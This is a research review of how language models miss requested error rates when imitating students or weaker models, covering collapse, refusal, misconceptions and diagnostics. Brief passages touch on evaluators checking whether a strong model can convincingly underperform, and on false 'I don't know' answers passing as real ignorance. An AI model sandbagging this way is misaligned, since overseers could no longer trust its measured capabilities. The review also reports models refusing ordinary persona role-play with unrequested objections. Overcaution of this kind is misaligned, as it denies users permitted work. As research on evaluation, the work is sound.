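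*KnowledgeGain* gives more direct evidence of the same kind. Human readers in that study answered wrongly 40.7 per cent of the time and chose "don't know" 24.1 per cent of the time. Adding a "don't know" option to the simulation cut right answers from 77.6 to 52.9 per cent and wrong answers from 22.4 to 8.5 per cent. The model was abstaining where people would have made mistakes. The study then added verbalised sampling, in which the model writes several answers with a probability for each and the simulation draws from that list. Wrong answers rose to 31.0 per cent and right answers fell to 38.2 per cent.

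Adjusting the temperature can slightly improve the spread of a model's answers to a single question. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 post-trained models with human test-takers in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* The larger models were too confident, and adjusting the temperature made their distributions of answers more like people's. The match was still too weak for the researchers to recommend using the models to try out new tests.

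### What a persona shows about a numerical target

A persona prompt doesn't give a target score, so a simulated fifth-grader that scores 97 hasn't failed to hit a target of 69. The model would first have to estimate how well fifth-graders do on the test, and a wrong estimate would produce a wrong score even if the model could hit any target exactly. Researchers could check the estimate by asking the model to predict the pupils' average.

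The prompt's wording may also raise the score. Balog and Bakken told the model to answer each question as a typical pupil would. If 70 per cent of pupils get a question right, the typical answer is the right one. In their data, success rates were most often between 70 and 80 per cent for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and near 20 per cent for tick-box questions. If every question had the usual rate for its format, a model that always gave the typical result would get 706 of the 750 right, or 94 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because some multiple-choice questions are much harder than others. Still, a good part of the models' apparent superhuman ability could come from following the prompt literally.

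A low score under a persona prompt can still show that a model is able and willing to give wrong answers. GPT-5.6 scored 32 per cent as a beginner, so a complete inability or refusal to give wrong answers on purpose can't explain why it scored 97.6 per cent when asked for 40. But a high score under a persona prompt doesn't show that a model can't or won't give wrong answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 97.2 per cent as a fifth-grader, yet came fairly close to the pupils' average once the prompt stated a rate.

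None of these studies shows whether preference tuning caused the missed scores, because none makes the same request of both a base model and its post-trained version. Gan and colleagues use "base" to mean a post-trained model whose score they have not yet lowered. The 11 models that Srivatsa and colleagues tested differ in size, family and training data all at once. The 2024 experimenters suspected that safety training interfered with their request and suggested repeating it on the base version of GPT-4, but did not do so.

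Huang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models across five model families and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training. However, they did not ask the models to aim for a particular score.

There is also evidence that preference tuning can help. *SMART* (2025) used DPO to train simulated students to follow a requested level of ability, and they matched it much better than students produced by other methods. The behaviour that preference tuning rewards may therefore matter more than the method itself. Still, comparisons of base and post-trained models on the A/B task make it likely that ordinary post-training contributes to missed scores. A direct test would be to ask every Olmo 3 checkpoint to get 70 per cent correct, with the same prompt and a temperature of 1.

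## Reproducing another answerer's mistakes

A simulated pupil can match a real pupil's score of 70 and still get different questions wrong. To reproduce another answerer's error profile, an imitator has to miss the same questions at similar rates and give the same wrong answers. In every row of the table, two answerers each get 70 of 100 questions right, and only the number of shared errors changes.

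| Both wrong | Both right | Exactly one right | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 49 | 42 | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | 54 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | −0.43 |

Two answerers whose mistakes are unrelated would share about 9 errors. If they share only 3, they get different results on more than half the test, even though their scores are identical.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* provides a way to interpret the last column. If an imitator copies a share of the target's right-or-wrong results and produces the rest independently at the same accuracy, its error consistency equals that share. A value of 0.52 therefore corresponds to copying about half the results. However, the measure is noisy. In the study's simulations, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 questions, which implies a width of about 0.4 with 100.

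Two answerers who miss the same question may still give different wrong answers. If both miss the same 9 questions out of 100 and each picks at random among three wrong options, they will give the same wrong answer on only about 3.

### What the imitator has to do

For each question, an imitator has to judge how likely the weaker answerer is to get it wrong, find the wrong answer it would give, and give that answer as often as the weaker answerer does.

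Collapse should hurt the imitator most when it has to give the wrong answer at the right frequency, because this requires a random draw. Judging difficulty and finding the likely mistake each have one best answer per question, so a model that always gives the same reply is at no disadvantage. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions it failed to sample from, which is consistent with this.

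How much sampling variation matters depends on the answerer being imitated. If 40 per cent of a class misses a question, an imitator needs to vary its answers between calls to reproduce that error rate. But a small model run at temperature 0 gives essentially the same answer every time, so an imitator that has lost its output diversity could in principle copy it perfectly.

Misjudged difficulty and collapse have different effects on the measurements. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, shows, error consistency is a rescaled covariance between the two answerers' chances of being right:

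κ = 2·covariance / (1 − chance overlap)

The weak answerer in the earlier example was right 95 per cent of the time on 50 easy questions and 45 per cent of the time on 50 hard ones. Suppose an imitator uses these frequencies but mistakes a quarter of the easy questions for hard ones and a quarter of the hard ones for easy ones. It still scores 70 per cent on average, but its error consistency with the weak answerer falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Collapse raised that value to 0.50 in the earlier example.

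### How hard students find a question

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of about 4,200 questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT. The prompt included the right answer, so the models didn't have to solve anything. The rank correlation between their ratings and the real difficulty averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 and GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

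The ratings also clustered towards the easy end of the scale. They varied too little between questions, whereas collapse is a lack of variety between repeated answers to one question. An imitator that relied on such ratings would make too few mistakes and spread them too evenly.

Other studies also found that models overestimate learners. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 0.33 on average, and by 0.47 when the prompt gave more context. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result, in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions.

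Simulating a class can work much better than asking for an estimate. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, models' direct estimates of the percentage of pupils who would answer correctly had correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 with the real percentages. When the researchers instead had a model answer as each of 300 pupils at four levels of ability, the correlations for individual models were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. For opinion surveys, by contrast, asking for the distribution worked better than pooling simulated answers.

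Varying the prompts probably helped. Giving 50 simulated grade 4 pupils different names raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.72, while giving them all the same name made little difference. The researchers could not tell whether the names worked by adding variety or by triggering stereotypes.

A high correlation shows only that the model ranks the questions well by difficulty. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) proposes measuring how alike two groups are by correlating how difficult each group finds the questions. The measure is designed to stay high when one group is more able than the other, so simulated pupils could do very well on it while making far fewer mistakes than real ones.

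### How hard another model finds it

Questions that are hard for students are often easy for language models. Li and colleagues used the right and wrong answers of 21 models to estimate how difficult each question was for models. These estimates correlated at only 0.13 to 0.39 with difficulty for people. On the medical exam, more than 90 per cent of the models solved 70 per cent of the questions in the hardest third for students.

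Models may also have less information about which questions are hard for other models than about which are hard for people. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. Their best probe predicted how hard competition mathematics problems are for people with a rank correlation of 0.88. The best correlation was 0.58 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose difficulty scores came from language models' success rates. Because the two sets contain different questions, and the arithmetic problems may vary less in difficulty, rating the same questions for both people and models would give a cleaner test.

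A weaker model's failures are fairly predictable from its past answers. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated detailed ability profiles for 41 models from one mathematics test and used them to predict which questions each model would get right on another test. Given one question that a model passed and one that it failed, the method gave the passed question the higher score 77 to 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that a record of the target's answers contains useful information, though the method is statistical and not a prompted imitator.

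An imitator does not seem to do much worse when it is a different model from its target. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested models from five families and found no consistent advantage for a model that predicted its own correctness over one that predicted another's. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), the average confidence of 20 models was usually a better predictor of whether a particular model would be right than that model's own confidence, and otherwise about as good.

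Both results suggest that models share a general sense of which questions are hard for them. This would help in imitating a typical model, but less in copying one model's particular weaknesses. In *PerfArena* (2026), a test of programming ability, GPT-5.4 mini passed 99 per cent of the time on easy problems and 73 per cent on hard ones, but only 24 per cent on number theory. There were only three number theory problems, and nearly every model did worst on them. Some of this weakness is therefore shared, although GPT-6 Astra still passed the number theory problems 90 per cent of the time.

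### Which wrong answer

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested whether models that are trying to answer correctly favour the same wrong answers as students. They collected 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects, each question answered by at least 50 students, and ran Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on them. For each question, they compared each model's probabilities for the three wrong options with the shares of students who chose them.

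For the models with 7 billion or more parameters, the average correlation was 0.28 to 0.37 when the model saw all the options and chose a letter. It was 0.13 to 0.18 when the researchers measured how likely the model was to produce each option's text without seeing the others. Each question's correlation is very noisy because it uses only three points.

The researchers also found that when models using the letter format got a question wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Model size made little difference. The smallest Qwen model chose that answer on 52 per cent of its 1,781 errors, and the largest on 59 per cent of its 435.

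These figures may be close to what an individual student would achieve. If 30, 20 and 15 per cent of students choose the three wrong options, a randomly chosen student who gets the question wrong has a 46 per cent chance of picking the most common mistake. Liu and colleagues do not report this figure for their real students, so it is unclear whether the models fall short, or by how much.

A model can match students' average accuracy without closely matching their mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B got 60.7 per cent of the questions right, and the students averaged 60.5 per cent, but the correlation between its probabilities for the wrong options and the students' choices was only 0.28.

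The post-trained versions generally matched the students' choices slightly better than the base models did. This fits the formula for the tuned log-odds. If graders reject all the wrong options equally, training lowers their total probability but leaves the odds between them unchanged. A correlation doesn't reflect the lower total, so a post-trained model can rank the students' most likely mistake above the other wrong options and still almost never make it.

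Role-play does not clearly help models choose the same wrong answers as real pupils. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, the simulated pupils' most popular wrong answer matched the real pupils' on 31 to 47 per cent of questions. For questions with four options, chance is 33 per cent, because only three options are wrong, and not 25 per cent as the study states. The weakest models may therefore have done no better than guessing.

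A strong model might do better at predicting another model's mistakes, because when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues found that this agreement is higher between more accurate models and between models from the same company. But their measure covers only questions that both models get wrong. A strong model imitating a weak one has to make most of its mistakes on questions it can answer correctly, where the 60 per cent figure may not apply.

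### Variety and likeness in Java errors

When an answer is a whole program, a model has to write the mistake itself instead of choosing from a list of wrong options. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write programs that compile but contain exactly one plausible logical error. They compared the results with 74,080 distinct incorrect programs that students had written for 37 introductory exercises.

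Their measure is an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Variety is the average distance between a model's own programs for the same exercise. Likeness is the distance from each of these programs to the closest student program, so a lower number means a closer match. The table averages the results over three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason first, and a loop in which the model criticises and revises its programs.

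| Model | Variety | Distance to closest student program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 21 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 48 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 35 |

Keramati and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that make more varied errors tend to make errors less like students'. The trade-off is loose. The correlation between variety and distance from the students' errors is 0.42 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 had both high variety and a close match. On exercises that students found harder, the models' errors were generally more varied and less like students'. Some of the trade-off may come from the measure, because longer programs have more places to differ, which raises both variety and distance.

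The study provides little evidence about collapse between separate calls. The models wrote several programs for each exercise at a temperature of 0, so the variety came mainly from the request for a set of programs rather than from random sampling. The likeness measure also does not account for frequency, so a model could score well by repeating one common student mistake.

Two of the researchers sorted 401 programs by type of error without knowing whether students or Claude Sonnet 4 had written them. Faulty conditions made up 46 per cent of Claude's errors and 25 per cent of the students'. Boundary errors, such as stopping a loop one step too early, made up 22 per cent of Claude's errors and 12 per cent of the students'. The total variation distance between the two distributions of error types is about 0.34.

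Part of that distance comes from the prompt, which asked for exactly one fault per program. About 28 per cent of the students' programs fitted no named category, often because they contained several faults. Without this uncategorised group, the distance is about 0.23. Keramati and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-4's mix of bugs became realistic once the prompt listed common errors and how often they occur.

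Claude's individual mistakes were convincing. The two researchers thought students had written 84 per cent of its programs, and rated them more plausible than the students' own, at 4.3 against 3.8 out of 5. The 84 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often they thought the real students' programs were written by students. A set of mistakes can still have the wrong mix even if each one is believable.

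### One model imitating another

Few experiments have tested whether a prompt can make one language model reproduce another's answers. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) came close. In it, a teacher model chose which questions to explain to a student model, usually a weaker one. The prompt showed the teacher a few of the student's answers, and the teacher predicted how the student would respond with and without an explanation. Choosing questions this way improved the student's accuracy more than the other methods tested, so the predictions must have contained some information. But the study aimed to improve the student's accuracy, and that improvement is only indirect evidence that the teacher could predict the student's mistakes.

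In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often language models correctly predicted the output of text classifiers, which do jobs such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Each classifier had labelled half of the texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a model that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50 per cent of the time.

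Given only a task description and the category names, the language models matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets. They must have shared at least 40 per cent of its errors. Adding examples of the classifier's answers, with explanations, changed the predictions only slightly. Explicitly telling the models to simulate the classifier generally made the match worse.

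Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models were mostly solving the task themselves. If so, the shared errors came from texts that mislead many systems or are mislabeled in the dataset, rather than from imitation. A test of imitation therefore needs to measure how many errors the two models share before asking one to imitate the other. On film reviews, the language models gave the correct label nearly every time, whatever the prompt. Similarly, GPT-5.6 kept its normal score when Gan and colleagues told it to imitate a weak model.

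Findings from simulating students apply only partly to simulating weaker models. They apply best to the choice of wrong answer, since students and models are drawn to the same wrong options. They are a poor guide to which questions a weaker model will miss, because difficulty for people is only weakly related to difficulty for models. Loss of output diversity should also matter less when simulating a weaker model than when simulating a class of pupils, if the weaker model gives nearly the same answer every time. The strong model will probably still fail to get enough questions wrong, because in both cases it has to answer incorrectly questions it could get right.

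### Prompting a strong model or using a small one

If the target is a particular small model, the simplest solution is to run it, since its answers have the right error profile by definition. Imitation is useful only when the small model is unavailable, or when an evaluator wants to know whether a strong model could imitate it convincingly.

Prompting a strong model to answer like a group of students often changes its accuracy too little. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4 to 91.4 per cent. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), most models scored noticeably lower when told to act as low performers, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 stayed at 99.0 per cent.

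*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a novice. Even if that is true of its reasoning, its score can fall a long way, as GPT-5.6's did when it played a beginner student.

A small model makes mistakes without being instructed to. The smallest Qwen model in the study by Liu and colleagues made four times as many errors as the largest, and its errors were almost as similar to the students' as the largest model's were. But a small model's accuracy is fixed, so someone who wants a score of 50 or 80 per cent has to find a different model, and that model will not necessarily miss the questions that students find hard. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which models of various sizes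 and families answered questions from a database course. The correlation between difficulty for these models and difficulty for real students was only 0.35.

Asking a moderately able model to play students may work better than either approach. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Gemma 2 9B answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, and question difficulty in its simulated classes correlated with real difficulty at 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74 in grades 4, 8 and 12. Qwen2.5-32B answered 93 per cent correctly, and its correlations were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.51. The researchers conclude that models that find the questions harder tend to be better at simulating students. But Llama 3 8B answered fewer questions correctly than Qwen, at 81 per cent, and its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44, so a lower score does not guarantee a better simulation. Users still need some real students' answers to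 check such a model against.

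## Refusing to be wrong, and slipping back to the right answer

A model can miss a target error rate even when it varies its answers well. Suppose a model has to fail 30 per cent of a 100-question test and picks 30 questions at random to get wrong. On five of them it declines to give a wrong answer, and on ten it begins a wrong solution and then corrects itself. It therefore gives only 15 wrong answers, half the number requested.

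Assistant training could plausibly cause both failures. According to *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests models on requests that go against their training habits, the requests in post-training data are generally for correct answers and rarely for wrong ones. In one of its tasks, the model is given ten simple questions and may answer only five correctly. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model trained to be correct and helpful uses its own knowledge to fill gaps in what a simulated student knows. The main experiments on these failures use only post-trained models, so they do not show how much comes from training and how much from the model knowing the answer.

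### One set of replies, three error rates

Suppose a model with a target error rate of 30 per cent gives 63 right answers, 27 wrong answers and 10 refusals. Its measured error rate depends on how the grader treats the refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 37 / 100 | 37% |
| Drop them | 27 / 90 | 30% |
| Count them separately | 27 / 100 | 27%, plus 10% refused |

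The model looks perfectly accurate only if the grader drops the refusals. In general, if w is the share of wrong answers and r is the share of refusals, the three error rates are w + r, w/(1 − r) and w. The highest and lowest differ by r, so the choice of rate matters little when a model refuses 1 per cent of the time and a lot at 10 per cent.

Dropping refusals also changes which questions are scored. If the model refuses mostly on easy questions, where a wrong answer is most obviously wrong, the remaining questions are harder than the original set. Counting refusals as a third outcome keeps every question in the test and still gives a single number for how far the result is from the target. The total variation distance between the result of 63% right, 27% wrong and 10% refused and a target of 70% right, 30% wrong and no refusals is 0.10.

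The best treatment depends on the purpose. The readers in *KnowledgeGain* said they didn't know on about a quarter of questions, so a simulated class that never said this would be unrealistic. For a safety evaluator, the type of refusal matters more, because a false "I don't know", unlike an open refusal, looks just like a real lack of knowledge.

Replies that contain an answer can be hard to grade too. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked a model for incorrect solutions to school arithmetic problems, then had it rewrite each one three times to make it more wrong. The results ranged from mostly correct solutions to nonsense. A reply that gives a wrong answer and then corrects it is just as hard to grade, because whether it counts as an error depends on whether the grader reads the first answer or the last.

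### Imitating a gap in knowledge

The main result of *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (Yang and Li, 2026) depends on the scoring rule. Yang and Li asked models for wrong solutions to 20 problems, mostly in university mathematics and physics, and specified one of five types of error each time. A reply counted as a success if it was wrong, showed the requested type of error and did not claim ignorance. They collected 2,700 replies across nine set-ups and three model configurations. The table gives success rates in per cent, calculated from the study's detailed results.

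| Type of error | What the model should imitate | Success, excluding refusals | Success, ignoring the refusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental slip | A mistake in arithmetic or copying | 81 | 81 |
| Knowledge gap | A missing definition, term or formula | 14 | 84 |
| Misconception | A faulty general idea | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong choice | The wrong method for the problem | 89 | 89 |
| Structural blindness | Overlooking how parts of the problem interact | 51 | 51 |

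Yang and Li used a program to find refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I don't remember". It flagged 424 replies, all to requests for a knowledge gap. The human rater had accepted 376 of these as valid errors before the program ruled them out.

In one flagged reply, the imagined student had to decide whether a set of points formed a subspace. The student vaguely recalled that the set had to be "closed under addition", was unsure what that meant, and gave no answer. A teacher might well find this realistic, since the prompt asked for a student who lacked a definition. The reply is useless to someone who needs a wrong answer, but it follows the request fairly closely, so it is a different problem from a refusal to give inaccurate answers.

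The count of 424 refusals is probably too high, because the program also flags replies that express doubt and then commit to an answer. Yang and Li have not measured the program's accuracy. A better rule would flag only replies without a final answer.

The nine set-ups gave the model different help. In the simplest one, it saw the problem, the type of error and some worked examples of errors. The other eight also supplied the correct answer. Seven of those added a checker that rejected unsuitable drafts, and the model kept trying until one passed. The checker was a second call to a language model, except in the last row, where it was a small classifier trained by Yang and Li. The table shows the percentage of successful replies, excluding refusals.

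| Set-up | o3, checked by GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct answer, one draft | 55 | 63 | 58 |
| Correct answer, one draft | 62 | 62 | 63 |
| Correct answer and checker | 50 | 70 | 69 |
| The same, with feedback on the rejected draft | 71 | 69 | 66 |
| Feedback, and a subject summary for the checker | 66 | 68 | 58 |
| Feedback, with examples and summaries that vary by error type | 66 | 61 | 69 |
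| Feedback, and 25 examples instead of 8 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| The same, with a summary for model and checker | 70 | 62 | 70 |
| Correct answer and trained classifier | 65 | 66 | 70 |

Most of these differences could come from the choice of questions. Yang and Li redrew the 20 questions at random and recalculated 18 comparisons between set-ups, and only two were clearly different from zero. Both were for o3 with GPT-4o, where feedback raised success by 21 points and the longer list of examples lowered it by 9.

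The refusal rule had a larger effect on the comparison between models, because GPT-5's apparent lead came almost entirely from replies that expressed ignorance. In the seven set-ups that supplied the correct answer and did not use the trained classifier, applying the rule lowered average success from 71 to 64 per cent for o3 with GPT-4o, from 83 to 65 per cent for GPT-5 and from 79 to 65 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

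About half of the replies on structural blindness failed, but the program flagged none of them, so refusal does not explain the failures. The rater recorded only whether a reply was both wrong and of the requested type, so the data don't show whether the failures were correct solutions or mistakes of another type. Correct solutions would suggest that the model had slipped back to the right answer, while other mistakes would suggest that it could not construct the requested one.

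These results are based on the first 20 questions in a larger collection and on one rater, who knew which error and set-up each reply came from. The refusal rule should still have a large effect in a better study, but the success rates may change.

### The competence paradox

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of making a broadly capable model behave like someone with partial knowledge. By the paper's standard, a good simulated student applies a misconception wherever it is relevant, keeps it throughout a conversation, and otherwise performs at the level of the student it simulates. A model that shows knowledge the student should lack fails this standard even when its answer is correct.

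*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied such failures in conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what they knew and misunderstood. Raphael, a third-grader, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he works out 325 − 74 as 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325, the model playing Raphael gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that Raphael's method produces.

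The model failed because it used its own method instead of Raphael's. Diversity collapse can't explain this failure, since Raphael's method gives exactly one answer to each subtraction and a model with no variety could play him perfectly.

The researchers examined 130 conversations containing 3,339 pupil replies. Human annotators had found at least one breach of the profile in every conversation. The pupil showed knowledge or used methods it should have lacked in 37 per cent of breaches in a first-grade addition task, 67 per cent in Raphael's task and 55 per cent in a fifth-grade science task. In another 8 to 12 per cent of breaches, the pupil recognised a misconception or learned from the teacher when the profile ruled this out. Because the researchers selected conversations with breaches, these figures show which kinds were common but can't be used to estimate how often simulated pupils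 break their profiles.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues returned to moments where the model had shown too much knowledge and tested whether it would break the profile again. They used four formats and ran each case three times. The table shows the percentage of replies that broke the profile when they tested GPT-5.3-chat, the model used in the original conversations.

| What the model saw before replying | Subtraction | Science |
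|---|---|---|
| The teacher's question alone | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| The earlier conversation, inside the standing instructions | 90.0 | 47.1 |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| A new conversation built from the model's own replies | 70.0 | 33.3 |

The single question produced the fewest breaches in four of the five model configurations. Tests that ask isolated questions may therefore make a simulated pupil look more reliable than it would be in a lesson. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a conversation, the model has to balance the pupil's misconception against responding to the teacher. The wording may also have contributed, because another model rewrote some of the questions to make sense alone.

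More capable models generally broke the profile less often, but more reasoning did not reliably help. Compared with no reasoning, high reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 break the profile slightly less often on single questions but more often in all three conversation formats. Longer reasoning may give the model more opportunity to work out the correct answer, though the experiment did not test this.

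These rates apply to difficult cases, since GPT-5.3-chat had already failed all of them. Selecting cases this way also puts GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage against the other models. The sample may be small, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases. Four language models graded the replies, and they were told that human annotators had rejected the original reply. When at least three of them agreed, a manual check of about 200 replies supported their verdict 81 per cent of the time.

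### Dropping a misconception after any feedback

A real pupil with a misconception should benefit more from an explanation of that misconception than from being told to try again. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated pupils respond the same way. They gave seven models a mathematics problem and a pupil's wrong answer, and told them to reply to a teacher as that pupil. The teacher addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong.

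Do and colleagues measured how often the pupil switched to the correct answer after each type of feedback. Their selective flip score is the switch rate after relevant feedback minus the average rate after the other two types. A pupil who always switched after relevant feedback and never after the other types would score 1. The table shows the percentage of switches on a set of arithmetic problems.

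| Model | Relevant feedback | Feedback on another misconception | "Wrong" only | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 68 | 59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91 | 89 | 73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 | 93 | 92 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B, instruct version | 95 | 94 | 93 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 96 | 95 | 95 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95 | 94 | 92 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 94 | 93 | 0.02 |

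The content of the feedback made almost no difference. Results were similar on a second set of problems from Eedi. Prompting the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their reasoning raised the score to 0.14 at most. Do and colleagues conclude that the models treat any correction as a cue to solve the problem again with their own knowledge. The models that most often found the correct answer without guidance were also the least selective.

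The prompt did not name the misconception, so the models might have failed because they could not identify it. A further test makes this less likely for the stronger models. When they first had to explain the pupil's wrong answer, their explanations were coherent and usually matched the misconception, but the models still abandoned it after feedback.

The study has no real pupils for comparison, and some pupils would find the right answer after being told only that they were wrong. But a success rate above 90 per cent after such feedback is hard to reconcile with a firm misconception. Training can change this behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of selective replies raised Qwen3-4B's score on the arithmetic problems by 0.56.

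### When greater capability helps

Xu and colleagues found that stronger models generally did better, but Balog and Bakken found that stronger models' scores on reading tests were further from those of real pupils in grades 4 to 6. Li and colleagues, cited in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, likewise found that highly capable models were particularly bad at suppressing their knowledge.

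The amount of detail in the prompt may explain the difference. Raphael's profile describes how he subtracts, and a model that is better at following instructions and doing arithmetic should be better at applying his method. The reading-test prompt mentions only that a typical pupil may not always answer correctly. It doesn't identify which facts a child would miss, and a stronger model knows more correct answers that it might give where a child would be wrong. Do and colleagues' prompt falls between the two in detail, since it supplies a wrong answer but the model must infer the reason for it.

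An experiment with explicit instructions supports this explanation. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told five Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect option on multiple-choice questions. They measured failures only on questions that the model answered correctly under normal instructions, which excluded most cases where it didn't know the answer. They also compared only the probabilities of the four option letters, so the model could not refuse. On three sets of questions, the smallest model still chose the correct option 96, 80 and 71 per cent of the time, above the 25 per cent expected from random choice. The largest did so 4, 1 and 1 per cent of the time.

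Larger models were not always better at following instructions to give wrong answers. Farajidizaji and Raina also told the models to give twice the correct answer to arithmetic problems. On one of three problem sets, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer instead of doubling it more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did, despite being better at arithmetic.

The explanation is tentative because the studies differ in their subjects, models and scoring. GPT-5.6's low score as a beginner student also shows that a strong model sometimes responds to a vague description. Giving the same models the same questions with both a vague and a detailed profile would test it better.

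If detail does help, a written misconception could be a practical way to set an error rate. Raphael gets subtractions that require borrowing wrong, except for a few small ones he knows by heart, and gets the rest right. A test in which 30 per cent of the problems require borrowing would give him an error rate of about 30 per cent, without choosing at random which answers should be wrong. This would work only if the model kept to his method throughout the test.

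### Personas that models decline to play

Some models refuse the role before they get to any question. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write introductions for fictional people with 26 listed attributes. HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, sometimes refused to portray a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against dehumanising or stereotypical depictions. It also rejected an accountant with no education as contradictory, and added that the character's high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit a stable accounting career. *The Chameleon's Limit*, their paper, quotes these refusals as examples and does not report how common they were.

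*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports refusal counts from a survey about abortion stigma with 627 imagined respondents. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused outright, for 8 to 10 per cent of respondents in each of three runs. It refused at least once for 61.2 per cent of respondents who had not finished high school, 34.8 per cent of those with only a high-school education, and 4.2 per cent of those with some college.

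Education may not have caused this difference. The stated reason for some refusals was the topic, and for others it was that the respondent was a minor. Younger people are less likely to have finished school. Refusal rates also varied strongly with race. Education is a poor measure of ability, and an opinion survey has no right answers to withhold. The study is better evidence that refusal rates can vary across a simulated population than that models avoid playing less able people.

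Uneven refusals can distort a group's average even when every remaining persona answers realistically. Suppose half of a simulated group have not finished high school and would score 50 on a test, while the other half have some college education and would score 80. The true average is 65. If the personas refused at the rates in the abortion survey and the grader dropped those who refused, the average would rise to 71.

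## Tests that tell collapse, refusal and inability apart

When a model makes too few mistakes, the score alone doesn't show why. An evaluator can take six further measurements:

- repeat each question;
- read the logit gap between the two likeliest answers;
- count refusals;
- give the same request to the matched base model, meaning the one from which developers made the assistant;
- ask the model to describe the target;
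- test whether it recognises the answer that the request calls for, for example by showing it the options and asking which one a pupil with a certain misconception would choose.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. It has two columns for inability, because a model that doesn't know the right answer behaves differently from one that doesn't know how the target errs.

| Measurement | Collapse | Refusal | Right answer unknown | Target's errors unknown |
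|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Nearly always the same | Refusals recur | Often varied, sometimes one stable mistake | Can vary, but in the wrong proportions |
| Logit gap | Wide, even when the prompt asks for a mix | Wide in favour of refusal wording | Usually narrow | No clear prediction |
| Refusal count | Near zero | High | Low, apart from honest "I don't know" | Near zero |
| Matched base model | Varies more, closer to the requested mix | Rarely refuses | Does no better | Does no better |
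| Description of the target | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate if the prompt states the rate | Inaccurate |
| Recognition of the requested answer | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails for the target's own mistake, succeeds for "any wrong answer" |

These predictions assume that only one explanation applies. A real model may refuse some questions and collapse on others, so it is more useful to estimate how much each explanation contributes to the gap between the actual and target error rates than to pick one.

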